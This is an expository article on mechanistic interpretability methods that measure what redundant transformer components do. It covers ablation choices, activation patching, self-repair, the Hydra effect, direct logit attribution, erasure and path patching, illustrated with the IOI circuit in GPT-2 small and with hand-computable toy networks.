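# Measuring what redundant neural network components do: direct effects, path patching, joint ablation and Shapley values

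## Why does removing one component understate what it does?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that studies which internal parts of a trained neural network produce a given behaviour, and how. Its most common experiment resembles a lesion study in neuroscience. The researcher disables one part, runs the network again on the same input and measures how much the behaviour suffers. Disabling a part is called *ablation*, and it is natural to measure what the part was doing by the size of the damage.

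That inference often fails for language models. Many contain *redundancy*, meaning that several components can each support the same behaviour, so none is individually necessary. When one is removed, later components may make up for part of the loss, an effect known as *self-repair*, so the measured damage is smaller than the removed component's contribution. To get around this, some methods measure a component's contribution while holding the others fixed, and others remove components in groups or restore them one at a time.

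### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. The most important transformer for this subject is GPT-2 small, an old, small model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI published in 2019. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes its layout in a form that suits ablation.

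At each token position the model keeps a vector called the *residual stream*, which starts as the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. Each of the model's twelve layers then adds to this vector through twelve attention heads and one multilayer perceptron, or MLP. An *attention head* assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, mixes the streams at those positions according to the weights, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the stream at the current position. Only heads move information between positions. An *MLP* works on one position at a time and passes the vector through a hidden layer of units called neurons. In an ablation experiment, the *component* is the single part that the researcher intervenes on, which can be a head, an MLP layer or a neuron.

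No component overwrites the stream. Each one adds a vector to it, so after the last layer the stream is a plain sum:

final stream = embeddings + outputs of all 144 heads + outputs of all 12 MLPs

The final layer normalisation subtracts the summed vector's mean and divides by a measure of its spread. The unembedding matrix then converts the result into one number per vocabulary token, called the token's *logit*. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and rescales them into probabilities.

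Although the stream is a sum, removing a component does not subtract exactly what it had added, for two reasons. The normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on every component, so removing one rescales all the others. More importantly, a head in layer 10 reads a stream that contains what the heads in layer 9 wrote. Removing a layer-9 head therefore changes the layer-10 head's input, which may change its output in either direction.

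For tasks with one right answer and one tempting wrong one, the usual metric is the *logit difference*, the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it more than any other metric. They reason that because components' outputs are summed, a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference, whereas the probability it adds depends on the other components' contributions. Adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Taking a difference also cancels out anything that raises both logits equally. However, the metric can also rise because the wrong answer's logit fell, which crude damage to the model sometimes causes.

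### Ablation and activation patching

To ablate a component, a researcher runs the model, replaces the component's output with another value, and recomputes everything after it. The resulting change in the model's output is the component's *total effect*. The measured effect depends on which replacement the researcher chooses.

Zero ablation, the simplest option, replaces the component's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, and they found the results noisy in practice. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, and removing it does damage unrelated to the task. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation substitutes its output on one other prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024)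 that these two methods delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts. Either method can therefore erase which name a head is passing on but preserve the fact that it is a name.

The choice of reference prompts therefore determines what an ablation removes. In a task that depends on a repeated name, averaging over prompts that all contain a repeated name would preserve the signal under study. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three different names, and did so separately for each sentence template to preserve grammatical information.

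Mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resample ablation inserts many real ones and averages their effects, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Hydra Effect*. An example by Neel Nanda shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre of the circle, a point the neurons never reach. Resampling always inserts values that the network does produce, and McGrath and colleagues think it is probably the most principled choice for that reason.

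*Activation patching* is a form of resampling in which the researcher chooses a second prompt that differs from the first in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the procedure with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a good model continues with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on the second prompt, say "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations. They then run the model on the Colosseum prompt with one component's activation replaced by the saved one, and record how the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" change. Repeating this for every component shows where the model handles the landmark's identity. If the second prompt were an Italian translation of the first, the results would show where the model represents the language of the text.

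The *clean* input is a prompt that produces the behaviour, and the *corrupted* input is a matched prompt that lacks the information behind it. Copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run is a resample ablation with a carefully chosen sample. Because the prompts are matched, patching reveals only the components that respond to the difference between them. If the prompts ask about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden, a component that detects "the answer is a country" behaves identically in both runs, so patching doesn't reveal it.

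### A circuit that survives the loss of its main heads

Researchers first learned most of what they know about redundancy in language models from one task. In *indirect object identification*, or IOI, the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong one is "John", the subject, whose name has already occurred twice. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small's logit for the right name exceeded its logit for the wrong one by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time.

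One simple way to solve the task is to collect the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues traced a *circuit* that does this, meaning a set of components and connections that they claim produces the behaviour. It has 26 attention heads in seven groups. A head's label gives its layer and then its number within the layer, both counted from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
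|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write that the name is a repeat, and where it stood |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first, and so signal the repetition by another route |
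| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the end of the prompt, read the second "John" and steer the name movers' attention away from that name |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little in the intact model and more once the name movers are gone |

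Three findings are good evidence that the three name movers write the answer. At the final position, they put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. When Wang and colleagues computed what each would write if it attended fully to a given name, that name was among the top five logits more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. These three heads also increased the logit difference more than any others in the model through their direct paths to the logits.

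Removing them, however, weakens the behaviour only slightly, rather than crippling it as we would expect. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) set the output of all three to zero, and the average logit difference fell by 11 percent, from 2.57 to 2.29. In odds, that is a fall from roughly 13 to 1 to roughly 10 to 1. They used 96 prompts from a single template for each of four random seeds, which is one reason their starting point differs from 3.56. Wang and colleagues had found an even smaller loss of 5 percent in 2022, using their own prompts and mean ablation. The result therefore does not depend on one ablation value or one set of prompts.

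Wang and colleagues found that several other heads had a sizeable effect on the answer once the name movers were removed, which is a reason not to conclude that the name movers never mattered much. They kept the eight strongest that did not already belong to another group and named them backup name movers, though they describe the cut-off for membership as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, one attends mostly to the first "John" and one mostly to the second. Backup heads 9.0 and 9.7 cannot change their output in response to the removal, because all heads in layer 9 read the same input and the name movers add their output only after that point. If the two heads' influence on the answer grows, the growth must arise in the later MLPs or the final normalisation.

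The same thing happens within the circuit itself. Wang and colleagues kept only the 26 heads active, with every other head set to its mean, and removed the name movers one after another. Removing 9.9 lowered the logit difference from 2.62 to 2.26, and then removing 10.0 lowered it to 1.91. Removing 9.6 as well raised it to 2.11. From that increase alone, one might conclude that 9.6 works against the right answer, even though it copies that answer.

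The MLPs may be another example. Removing any single MLP other than the first leaves GPT-2 small able to do the task, but removing all eleven later MLPs together lowers the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model prefers the wrong name. The MLPs could be redundant, or a model missing eleven of its twelve MLPs could be too badly damaged to do any task. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

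### Three networks small enough to compute by hand

Methods for measuring each head's contribution are hard to check in GPT-2 because nobody knows the true contributions independently of those methods. Mueller, in a paper on causation in neural networks, recommended building toy models with known forms of redundancy. The three below are about as small as such models can be. Each takes an input signal s, which is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and produces a single logit, which stands in for the logit difference.

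- BACKUP: A = 2s, B = 1.5s(1 − A/2), logit = A + B
- EITHER-INPUT: a = b = s, C = min(1, a + b), logit = C
- BOTH-INPUTS: a = b = s, C = ab, logit = C

In BACKUP, A represents a name mover and B a later head that reads A's output. On the clean input, A equals 2. The bracket in B's formula is then 1 − 1 = 0, so B is 0 and the logit is 2. Setting A to zero raises the bracket to 1 and B to 1.5, which makes the logit 1.5. Removing A therefore lowers the logit by 0.5, a quarter of what A was supplying. Removing B instead leaves the logit unchanged, because B was already at zero.

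In EITHER-INPUT, a and b both equal 1 on the clean input, and C caps their sum at 1. Setting either one to zero lowers the sum from 2 to 1, so C is still 1 and the logit doesn't change, even though a and b together account for the entire logit. BOTH-INPUTS multiplies a and b instead of adding them, so setting either one to zero makes the product zero and lowers the logit by the full 1.

| Network | Clean logit | Component set to zero | Logit afterwards | Cost |
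|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACKUP | 2 | A | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| BACKUP | 2 | B | 2 | 0 |
| EITHER-INPUT | 1 | a | 1 | 0 |
| EITHER-INPUT | 1 | b | 1 | 0 |
| EITHER-INPUT | 1 | C | 0 | 1 |
| BOTH-INPUTS | 1 | a | 0 | 1 |
| BOTH-INPUTS | 1 | b | 0 | 1 |
| BOTH-INPUTS | 1 | C | 0 | 1 |

Every component outputs zero on the corrupted input, so zero ablation is the same as resampling from that input, and the objection that zero is arbitrary does not apply here. Mean ablation over one clean and one corrupted input would halve the effects of removing A in the first network and a or b in the third, and would leave the effects that were zero unchanged.

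BOTH-INPUTS shows that removing one component can also overstate what it does. The network's logit is only 1, but the drops from removing a and b separately add up to 2, so treating each drop as that component's share would credit the two components with twice the actual logit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), a study of neuron groups in pre-trained language models, makes the general point that a single ablation can overstate or understate a component's role.

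### Overdetermination and preemption

BACKUP and EITHER-INPUT both hide components from single ablation, but the literature on causation gives a reason to distinguish them. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, in which either part suffices. This is a helpful first approximation, but it comes close to treating the two patterns as one.

The simplest way to test whether one event caused another is to consider whether the second would have happened without the first. This is called the *but-for test*, and ablation applies it to a component. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers have adopted this test without attending to its well-known failures, and illustrates two of them with an old example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a glass bottle. If both rocks hit at the same instant and either would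 have been enough to break the bottle, this is *overdetermination*. Removing just one throw would not save the bottle, so the but-for test wrongly implies that neither throw was a cause. If Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was, this is *preemption*, in which one cause keeps another from acting. The test wrongly implies that Suzy's throw was not a cause, because without it Billy's rock would have broken the bottle.

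EITHER-INPUT is a case of overdetermination. Both a and b are active on the clean input and each is sufficient, but C has a ceiling, so having both active has no more effect than having one. Mueller describes a softer version, in which two neurons feed a third whose response flattens out once either is on. BACKUP is a case of preemption, since A's output enters the formula for B and holds B at zero.

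The two cases differ in what changes after the first removal. Removing A from BACKUP raises B from 0 to 1.5, so a researcher who has found A and looks for components that have changed will also find B. Removing a from EITHER-INPUT leaves b at 1 and changes nothing else in the network. Mueller therefore expects preemption to be easier to detect, since known components give a place to start, and thinks that overdetermination may require a search over sets of components.

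Mueller also holds that under preemption a simple ablation will at least find the active cause and miss only the backup. This is true of BACKUP, where removing A changes the output by 0.5, but only because B is an imperfect substitute. If the 1.5 in B's formula were 2, removing A would not change the output either. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) makes a stricter claim, that under both patterns removing any one candidate cause leaves the outcome unchanged. Mueller's claim still tends to hold for real models because backups in transformers tend to compensate only partially. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70 percent compensation from McGrath and colleagues, which leaves about 30 percent of the original effect visible, close to the 25 percent in BACKUP.

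Researchers can still miss a remainder of that size. Mueller notes that those who measure graded effects usually then apply a threshold and include in the circuit only the components whose effects exceed it. With a threshold of 0.6, component A, which supplies 2, would be left out, while a component that supplies 0.7 and has no backup would be included. Mueller argues that this is a problem even for someone willing to miss a few components to keep the search manageable, because the omissions would not be random. If models encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablation will hide those kinds in particular.

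Preemption has been documented in real language models, and Mueller counts the backup name movers among the cases. The evidence for overdetermination is much weaker. In 2024 Mueller conceded that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when several components push the output in the same direction, their effects usually add up, so each remains detectable. Wang and colleagues had doubted that training would produce perfectly redundant parts, though they thought redundancy more likely on a narrow slice of a model's inputs. In Mueller's example, one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms might have the same effect on a third that predicts country names, as long as the test questions are all of one type. With more varied questions, their effects would differ.

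Later work suggests that redundancy is common but doesn't settle the point. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, including Mueller, 2026) says both patterns are probably frequent, but infers this from how widespread redundancy is in neural networks generally. The 2026 study of neuron groups tested every subset of selected groups in models from three families and found that more than one group can be sufficient for the same behaviour. Both overdetermination and preemption would produce that result, because a group that is sufficient when tested alone may have been doing nothing while the rest of the network was intact.

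This distinction affects which remedy works. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern proposed repairing the but-for test by holding some other parts of the system fixed while removing the suspected cause. This works in BACKUP, where removing A while holding B at 0, its value on the clean input, lowers the logit by the full 2. It doesn't help in EITHER-INPUT, where holding b at its clean value of 1 keeps C at 1, so removing a still has no effect.

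## What does a component's direct effect on the logits show?

In BACKUP, A's *direct effect* is the full loss of 2 that appears when B is held fixed. In general, a component's direct effect is the change in the output when its contribution changes but every later component keeps its value from the original input. Unlike the total effect, it excludes later components' responses to the change.

### Splitting the logits into contributions

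The direct effect is easy to compute in a transformer because the final residual stream is a sum. Let r be the stream at the last token position, and let c₁, c₂ and so on be the vectors that the components added to it there, with the embeddings counted as one more component:

r = c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …

Let S be the measure of spread by which the final normalisation divides. Apart from that division, every step from the stream to the logits is linear up to a constant, so applying the steps to a sum gives the same result as applying them to each term and adding up. They therefore collapse into a single vector for each token. If d is the right answer's vector minus the wrong answer's, then

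logit difference = d·r / S + constant = d·c₁/S + d·c₂/S + d·c₃/S + … + constant

Each term is one component's direct effect. If the dot product of d with a head's output is 6 and S is 4, the head contributes 6/4 = 1.5 to the logit difference.

The logit difference ignores any shift common to all the logits. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) notes that such a shift has no effect on the softmax probabilities. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) instead remove the shift by subtracting the mean logit from every logit, and then follow only the correct token's logit.

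The sum includes only vectors written at the last position. In the IOI circuit, the nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads write the information they contribute at earlier positions, and a later attention head has to move it to the last position. What these nine heads write at the earlier positions therefore has a direct effect of exactly zero, however much the answer depends on it.

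### Projecting an output and swapping it

Researchers compute direct effects in two ways that can give different answers. In *direct logit attribution*, they project the component's output onto the answer direction, which gives the term d·c/S above. They can get this value for every component from one run, without intervening on the model.

The other way is to intervene. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) run the model normally and then, at the very end, replace a head's output in the stream with its average output. All other components have already computed their outputs by then, so the replacement doesn't affect them. If c′ is the replacement, the logit difference changes by d·(c′ − c)/S.

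When the replacement is zero, this has the same size as the direct logit attribution, with the sign reversed. With any other replacement, the two differ by whatever the replacement contributes. Suppose a head adds 1.5 to the logit difference on one prompt and 1.2 on an average prompt. Its direct logit attribution is 1.5, but swapping in its average output lowers the logit difference by only 0.3. Most of the 1.5 is a constant preference for one word over the other, regardless of the prompt. *The Hydra Effect* treats the discrepancy as usually negligible if the replacement comes from suitable prompts, since the head's output on an unrelated prompt rarely promotes the same answer. A head in a small model called gelu-4l, described below, is an exception.

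Both calculations need a value for S, which depends on all the components together. Researchers usually freeze it at its value in the original run. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) did this for Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, on multiple-choice questions, which gave every component's direct effect without a separate run for each. The paper identified 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs). Patching their direct effects recovered almost all of the model's performance.

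Other researchers leave out the normalisation, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) does when decomposing the final stream. This doesn't affect the ranking of components on a single prediction, because S divides every term equally. But S varies between predictions, so *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) warns that omitting it distorts the sizes of the contributions. Freezing S keeps the sizes right for the original run, but doesn't account for how removing a component would change S.

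### Self-repair as the gap between two effects

If no later component responded to an ablation and S stayed the same, the logit would fall by exactly the ablated head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the departure from that prediction:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit when the head is ablated and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. In the paper's example, a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

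In BACKUP, ablating A changes A's direct effect by −2 and the logit by −0.5, so self-repair is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5. B's direct effect rises by the same amount, from 0 to 1.5. Because the logit is a sum, self-repair must equal the total change in the later components' direct effects plus any change due to S, which BACKUP lacks. A researcher can therefore work out where the repair took place as well as its size.

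The table gives the values for all three small networks. It lists effects as losses, so self-repair is the direct effect minus the total effect.

| Network | Component | Direct effect | Total effect | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACKUP | A | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| BACKUP | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EITHER-INPUT | a or b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EITHER-INPUT | C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| BOTH-INPUTS | a or b | 0 | 1 | −1 |
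| BOTH-INPUTS | C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Self-repair does not measure redundancy in general. In EITHER-INPUT, a and b are perfect substitutes, but the equation gives 0 because neither has a direct path to the logit and removing only one of them changes nothing.

The −1 in BOTH-INPUTS has a different cause. There, a works entirely through C, and removing it stops C from working. Rushing and Nanda call a negative value "downstream breakage" when the ablated head had a positive direct effect, and leave it out of their study. Breakage can still hide repair, because the equation gives only the net effect. If removing a head lowers the logit by 0.6 through a later head that depends on its output, and a backup head raises it by 0.6, measured self-repair is zero.

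*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) uses the same definition. It measures repair in models from the Pythia, OPT and Llama families as the gap between the actual output and a baseline in which later components do not respond. In Pythia-410M, it removed the first ten retrieval heads (heads that fetch information from earlier in the prompt) one at a time. The net response of the backups grew, and the effect of the heads that suppress copied words shrank to nearly zero.

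### Removing whole layers: the Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the first systematic comparison of direct and total effects in a model much larger than GPT-2 small. They used a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking for the sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time, using activations from 15 other prompts, and measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest.

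For most layers and prompts, they found that a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also disrupt layers that depend on it. The two measures also correlated poorly except in the late layers.

To find out why, they recomputed every later layer's direct effect after each ablation. In their examples, ablating an attention layer with a large direct effect made a later attention layer contribute more. The Hydra effect is named after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Most other attention layers barely changed. Many of the later MLPs lowered the favoured token's logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

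McGrath and colleagues then compared the size of each direct effect with the total change in later layers, across all the prompts. The relationship was strongest at layer 23, where the direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance in those changes. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was, while the 70 percent mentioned earlier measures how complete it was in the middle layers, where it was strongest. Attention layers accounted for more of the compensation when the ablated layer was early, but when layer 23 was ablated, almost all of it came from MLPs that had become less suppressive.

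The study also found that the Chinchilla model compensated even though its developers had trained it without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so favors redundant components. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads arise from dropout, but dropout cannot explain the compensation in this model.

These results came from one model and one kind of prompt. Removing a whole attention layer is also a large disturbance, which might cause responses that removing a single head would not.

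### Removing single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested this by ablating individual heads in Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens of ordinary text from the Pile, its training dataset. For each head, they measured the average direct effect on the correct next token's logit. They also measured the total effect, which is the average change in that logit when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text. For many heads, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. Later-layer heads in other model families and sizes showed the same pattern on the 2 percent of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest.

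The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. For two heads in Pythia-410M that showed repair on average, the amount on individual tokens ranged from far less than the head's direct effect to more than all of it. When the repair exceeded the direct effect, the model did better without the head. Another head in the same model, 20.14, had substantial direct effects that showed no clear correlation with the damage from removing it. These results rule out any simple correction, such as assuming that later components always restore 70 percent of the direct effect and scaling up the measured damage to match.

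Part of the repair came from an unexpected place. Pythia-1B feeds the same input to the attention heads and the MLP in each layer, so nothing comes after the heads in the last layer except the final normalisation. Some of those heads showed self-repair all the same. Rushing and Nanda worked out how this happens. If S is the normalisation divisor in the original run and S′ the divisor after the ablation, then for such a head

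Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.2 to the original logit and increases the lost contribution to 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Self-repair is therefore 0.19, more than a third of the head's direct effect, even though no other component has changed its output.

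The divisor tends to shrink because components that support the same answer often write in similar directions, so removing one shortens the summed vector. Rushing and Nanda checked this for head 11.2 of Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effects were largest. The divisor fell on 91 percent of these tokens under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another last-layer head could raise the correct logit even on tokens where that head contributed positively to it.

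They estimate that normalisation restores around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. They capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 before averaging, because the uncapped values were too extreme to interpret, and they regard the result as a rough indication only. An average of 30 percent could come from complete restoration on 30 percent of tokens and none on the rest. They also sometimes describe the figure as 30 percent of the *self-repair*, which is a different quantity. If a head contributes 1 logit and later changes restore 0.6 logits, including 0.3 from normalisation, then normalisation has restored 30 percent of the direct effect but supplied half of the self-repair. Later work disputes how large normalisation's share is.

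Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to individual MLP neurons. In Pythia-160M, they ablated head 10.11, which comes just before the final MLP layer. On tokens where that layer repaired the most, the neuron responsible for the largest share of the repair usually had a negative direct effect on the correct token's logit before the ablation and a less negative one afterwards. They call this *anti-erasure*.

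A few neurons often did much of the repair. For one head in Llama-7B, the most active of the layer's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. But the neurons involved changed with the text. The researchers listed the ten neurons that did most to repair head 10.11 on each token, and no neuron made the list on more than 16 percent of tokens. Roughly 40 percent of the neurons in a final layer also changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out, so the strongest few don't fully explain the repair.

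Rushing and Nanda think that incomplete repair does limited harm to the search for circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large proportional error in measured effects rarely changes which components a researcher selects. They accept that components near the cut-off can be wrongly included or left out. Mueller's point that such omissions may not be random applies here too.

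### A head whose direct effect tells most of the story

For some components, the direct effect seems to capture nearly all of what matters. Successor heads turn an item in an ordered sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second". Gould and colleagues found them in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They identified these heads from the models' weights, by calculating which output token a head would promote if it attended only to a given input token, so the direct effect was a separate check on what the heads do in practice.

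Head 12.0 in Pythia-1.4B was tested on 64 prompts from real text that called for the next label in a numbered or lettered list. On every prompt, replacing this head's output at the end of the network lowered the correct token's logit more than replacing any other head's output did.

Gould and colleagues also measured the head's direct, indirect and total effects on 128 longer passages. To measure the indirect effect, they replaced the head's output for later components but restored the original at the end. They then asked what share of the head's total reduction in prediction error came from passages that required a successor.

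| Share of error reduction from successor passages | Resample ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 33% | 38% |
| Total effect | 30% | 27% |
| Indirect effect | 5.8% | 6.5% |

Under resampling, the direct and total effects give nearly the same share, and the indirect share is small. Gould and colleagues take this as some evidence that later components matter little to how the head produces successors. The evidence is weaker than it looks because each percentage is a share of its own total, so 33 and 30 percent could belong to effects of quite different sizes. The figures show that the head's direct output and its overall influence help with a similar mix of tasks, but not that removing the head lowers the logits by as much as it directly contributes, as it would without self-repair. The gap under mean ablation, 38 percent against 27, is also too wide to call close agreement.

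### Components that the direct effect misses

In both EITHER-INPUT and BOTH-INPUTS, C accounts for the entire direct effect because it is the only component that writes to the logit. In BOTH-INPUTS, measuring direct effects therefore misses two components that ordinary ablation easily detects.

The same happens in real models to any component that acts through later ones. In the Chinchilla model, ablating early layers did a lot of damage although those layers had almost no direct effect. In the IOI circuit, measuring direct effects identifies the name movers and the negative name movers but largely misses the S-inhibition heads, which affect the output mainly by changing where the name movers attend.

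Even a component late in the network may have no direct effect on the logits. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, found late heads with zero direct logit attribution in a Gemma model. Ablating these heads still changed how strongly the model favoured the sign it wrote, because they acted through later MLPs. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* notes that MLPs are non-linear, so if a head's output points towards the answer only after an MLP has processed it, no linear projection of the original output will reveal the head's contribution.

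Dormant backups such as B in BACKUP go undetected for another reason: they contribute little in the intact model. Gong and colleagues found that one backup name mover in GPT-2 small contributed 0.07 to the logit difference in the intact model and 0.21 after they removed the main name movers, while a randomly chosen head stayed near zero. Someone ranking heads by direct effect in the intact model would have no reason to pick out this backup. Researchers use the increase to search for backups, but they can see it only after removing the right heads.

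### Output that later components erase

The direct effect can also overstate how much a component changes the answer. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component P adds 1 to the correct logit, and a later component N reads P's output and subtracts 0.7. P's direct effect is 1, but removing P also stops N from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The equation gives 0.7 of self-repair, although no spare component has taken over P's function.

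*The Hydra Effect* uses two toy models to show that the gap alone cannot distinguish this from a true backup. In both, x equals the input u, and the model's output is x plus the output of a later component.

- Erasure: the later component always outputs −x, so the output is 0 with or without x.
- Self-repair: the later component outputs 0 when x is intact and u when x is missing, so the output is u either way.

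In both models x has a direct effect of u and a total effect of zero, so measured self-repair is u. A researcher has to look at the later component in the intact run to tell the models apart. That component cancels x in the erasure model, so x never influences the output, but it does nothing in the self-repair model, where x supplies the entire output.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a real head whose output later heads erase. It is head 0.2, in the first layer of gelu-4l, a four-layer transformer that Neel Nanda trained for interpretability research. They measured how much of the head's output remained in the residual stream by projecting the stream onto that output, with a value of 1 meaning that all of it remained. On 300 samples of training text, the typical value stayed close to 1 through the first two layers, then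 fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads.

Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91 percent of head 0.2's output. To check that they were responding to head 0.2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the information those heads copy, leaving everything else in place. The value after that layer then stayed at 0.91, so the six heads were responding to head 0.2, and a shared earlier cause could not explain the cancellation.

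This affects direct logit attribution because head 0.2's output happens to point towards certain words. Janiak and colleagues wrote four prompts on which the model correctly predicted one of these words. In one, "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model preferred "bottom" to "top", and direct logit attribution credited head 0.2 with a significant part of that preference. The head's attribution stayed the same when the researchers gave it unrelated text as input, so it could not have been using the cupboard sentence to choose the answer. The same replacement greatly changed the attribution of the other heads that scored highest on these prompts.

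On ordinary text, the erasing heads cancelled about 61 percent of head 0.2's apparent contribution to the gap between the model's top two predictions. The correlation between the two contributions was −0.70, counting only the part of the erasing heads' output that depended on head 0.2. In the earlier forum version of *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, the correlation was only −0.16 when the researchers used the erasing heads' entire output, possibly because those heads also have other functions. Someone who compared only the heads' direct effects would therefore have had little chance of noticing the cancellation.

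The example is stronger evidence against projection than against direct effects in general. Head 0.2's attribution barely changes when its input changes, so replacing its output at the end of the network with its output on another text would give a direct effect close to zero, which is correct for the cupboard prompt. This replacement does not solve the problem with P and N if P's output depends on the prompt. P's direct effect is then 1 by either method, and N still removes most of it.

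Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model and say that others need to find out how general the behaviour is. Nobody appears to have disputed their result in print. The suppressive MLPs in Chinchilla and the neurons in Pythia and Llama suggest that partial erasure is common in larger models too. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports possible further evidence from Oskin, who found that across 18 models, contributions against the predicted token outweighed those in its favour by a median factor of seven. However, this is a measure of opposition in the intact model, which counts as erasure only if the opposing components are responding to what they cancel.

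Janiak and colleagues recommend measuring direct effects over varied prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant preference for one word averages out. They also recommend using activation patching to capture indirect effects. But patching a whole component mixes all its indirect effects. To measure how much of P's influence passes through N, a researcher has to change only what N receives from P.

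## What does path patching isolate?

*Path patching* changes the signal that a component sends along chosen routes and leaves its other routes alone. Wang and colleagues introduced it to trace the IOI circuit. Their version uses an ordinary IOI sentence as the original prompt and the same sentence with its names replaced by three random ones as the new prompt. The sender is an attention head, and the receiver is either the final residual stream or one of a later head's three inputs. These inputs are the query, the keys and the values. The head compares the query with the key at each position to determine how much to attend there, and the values are what it copies from the positions it attends to.

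### Four runs of the model

1. Run the model on the new prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save every activation.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, giving the sender its output from run 1. Freeze every other head at its output from run 2, but recompute the MLPs and the normalisation. Save the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run it on the original prompt once more, changing nothing except the receiver's input, which takes the value saved in run 3. Recompute everything after the receiver and record the logit difference.

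Freezing the heads in run 3 blocks every route from the sender to the receiver that passes through another head. In run 4 the sender has its original output back, so the change can reach the logits only through the receiver. Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

In BACKUP, patching the path from A straight to the logit with B frozen gives A's direct effect, a drop of 2 in the logit. To measure the path through B, we let B receive 0 from A while A still sends 2 to the logit. B rises to 1.5 and the logit rises to 3.5, which is a drop of −1.5. The two effects add up to 0.5, the same drop as when we ablate A. Path patching therefore separates A's large direct contribution from B's compensation, which offsets most of it.

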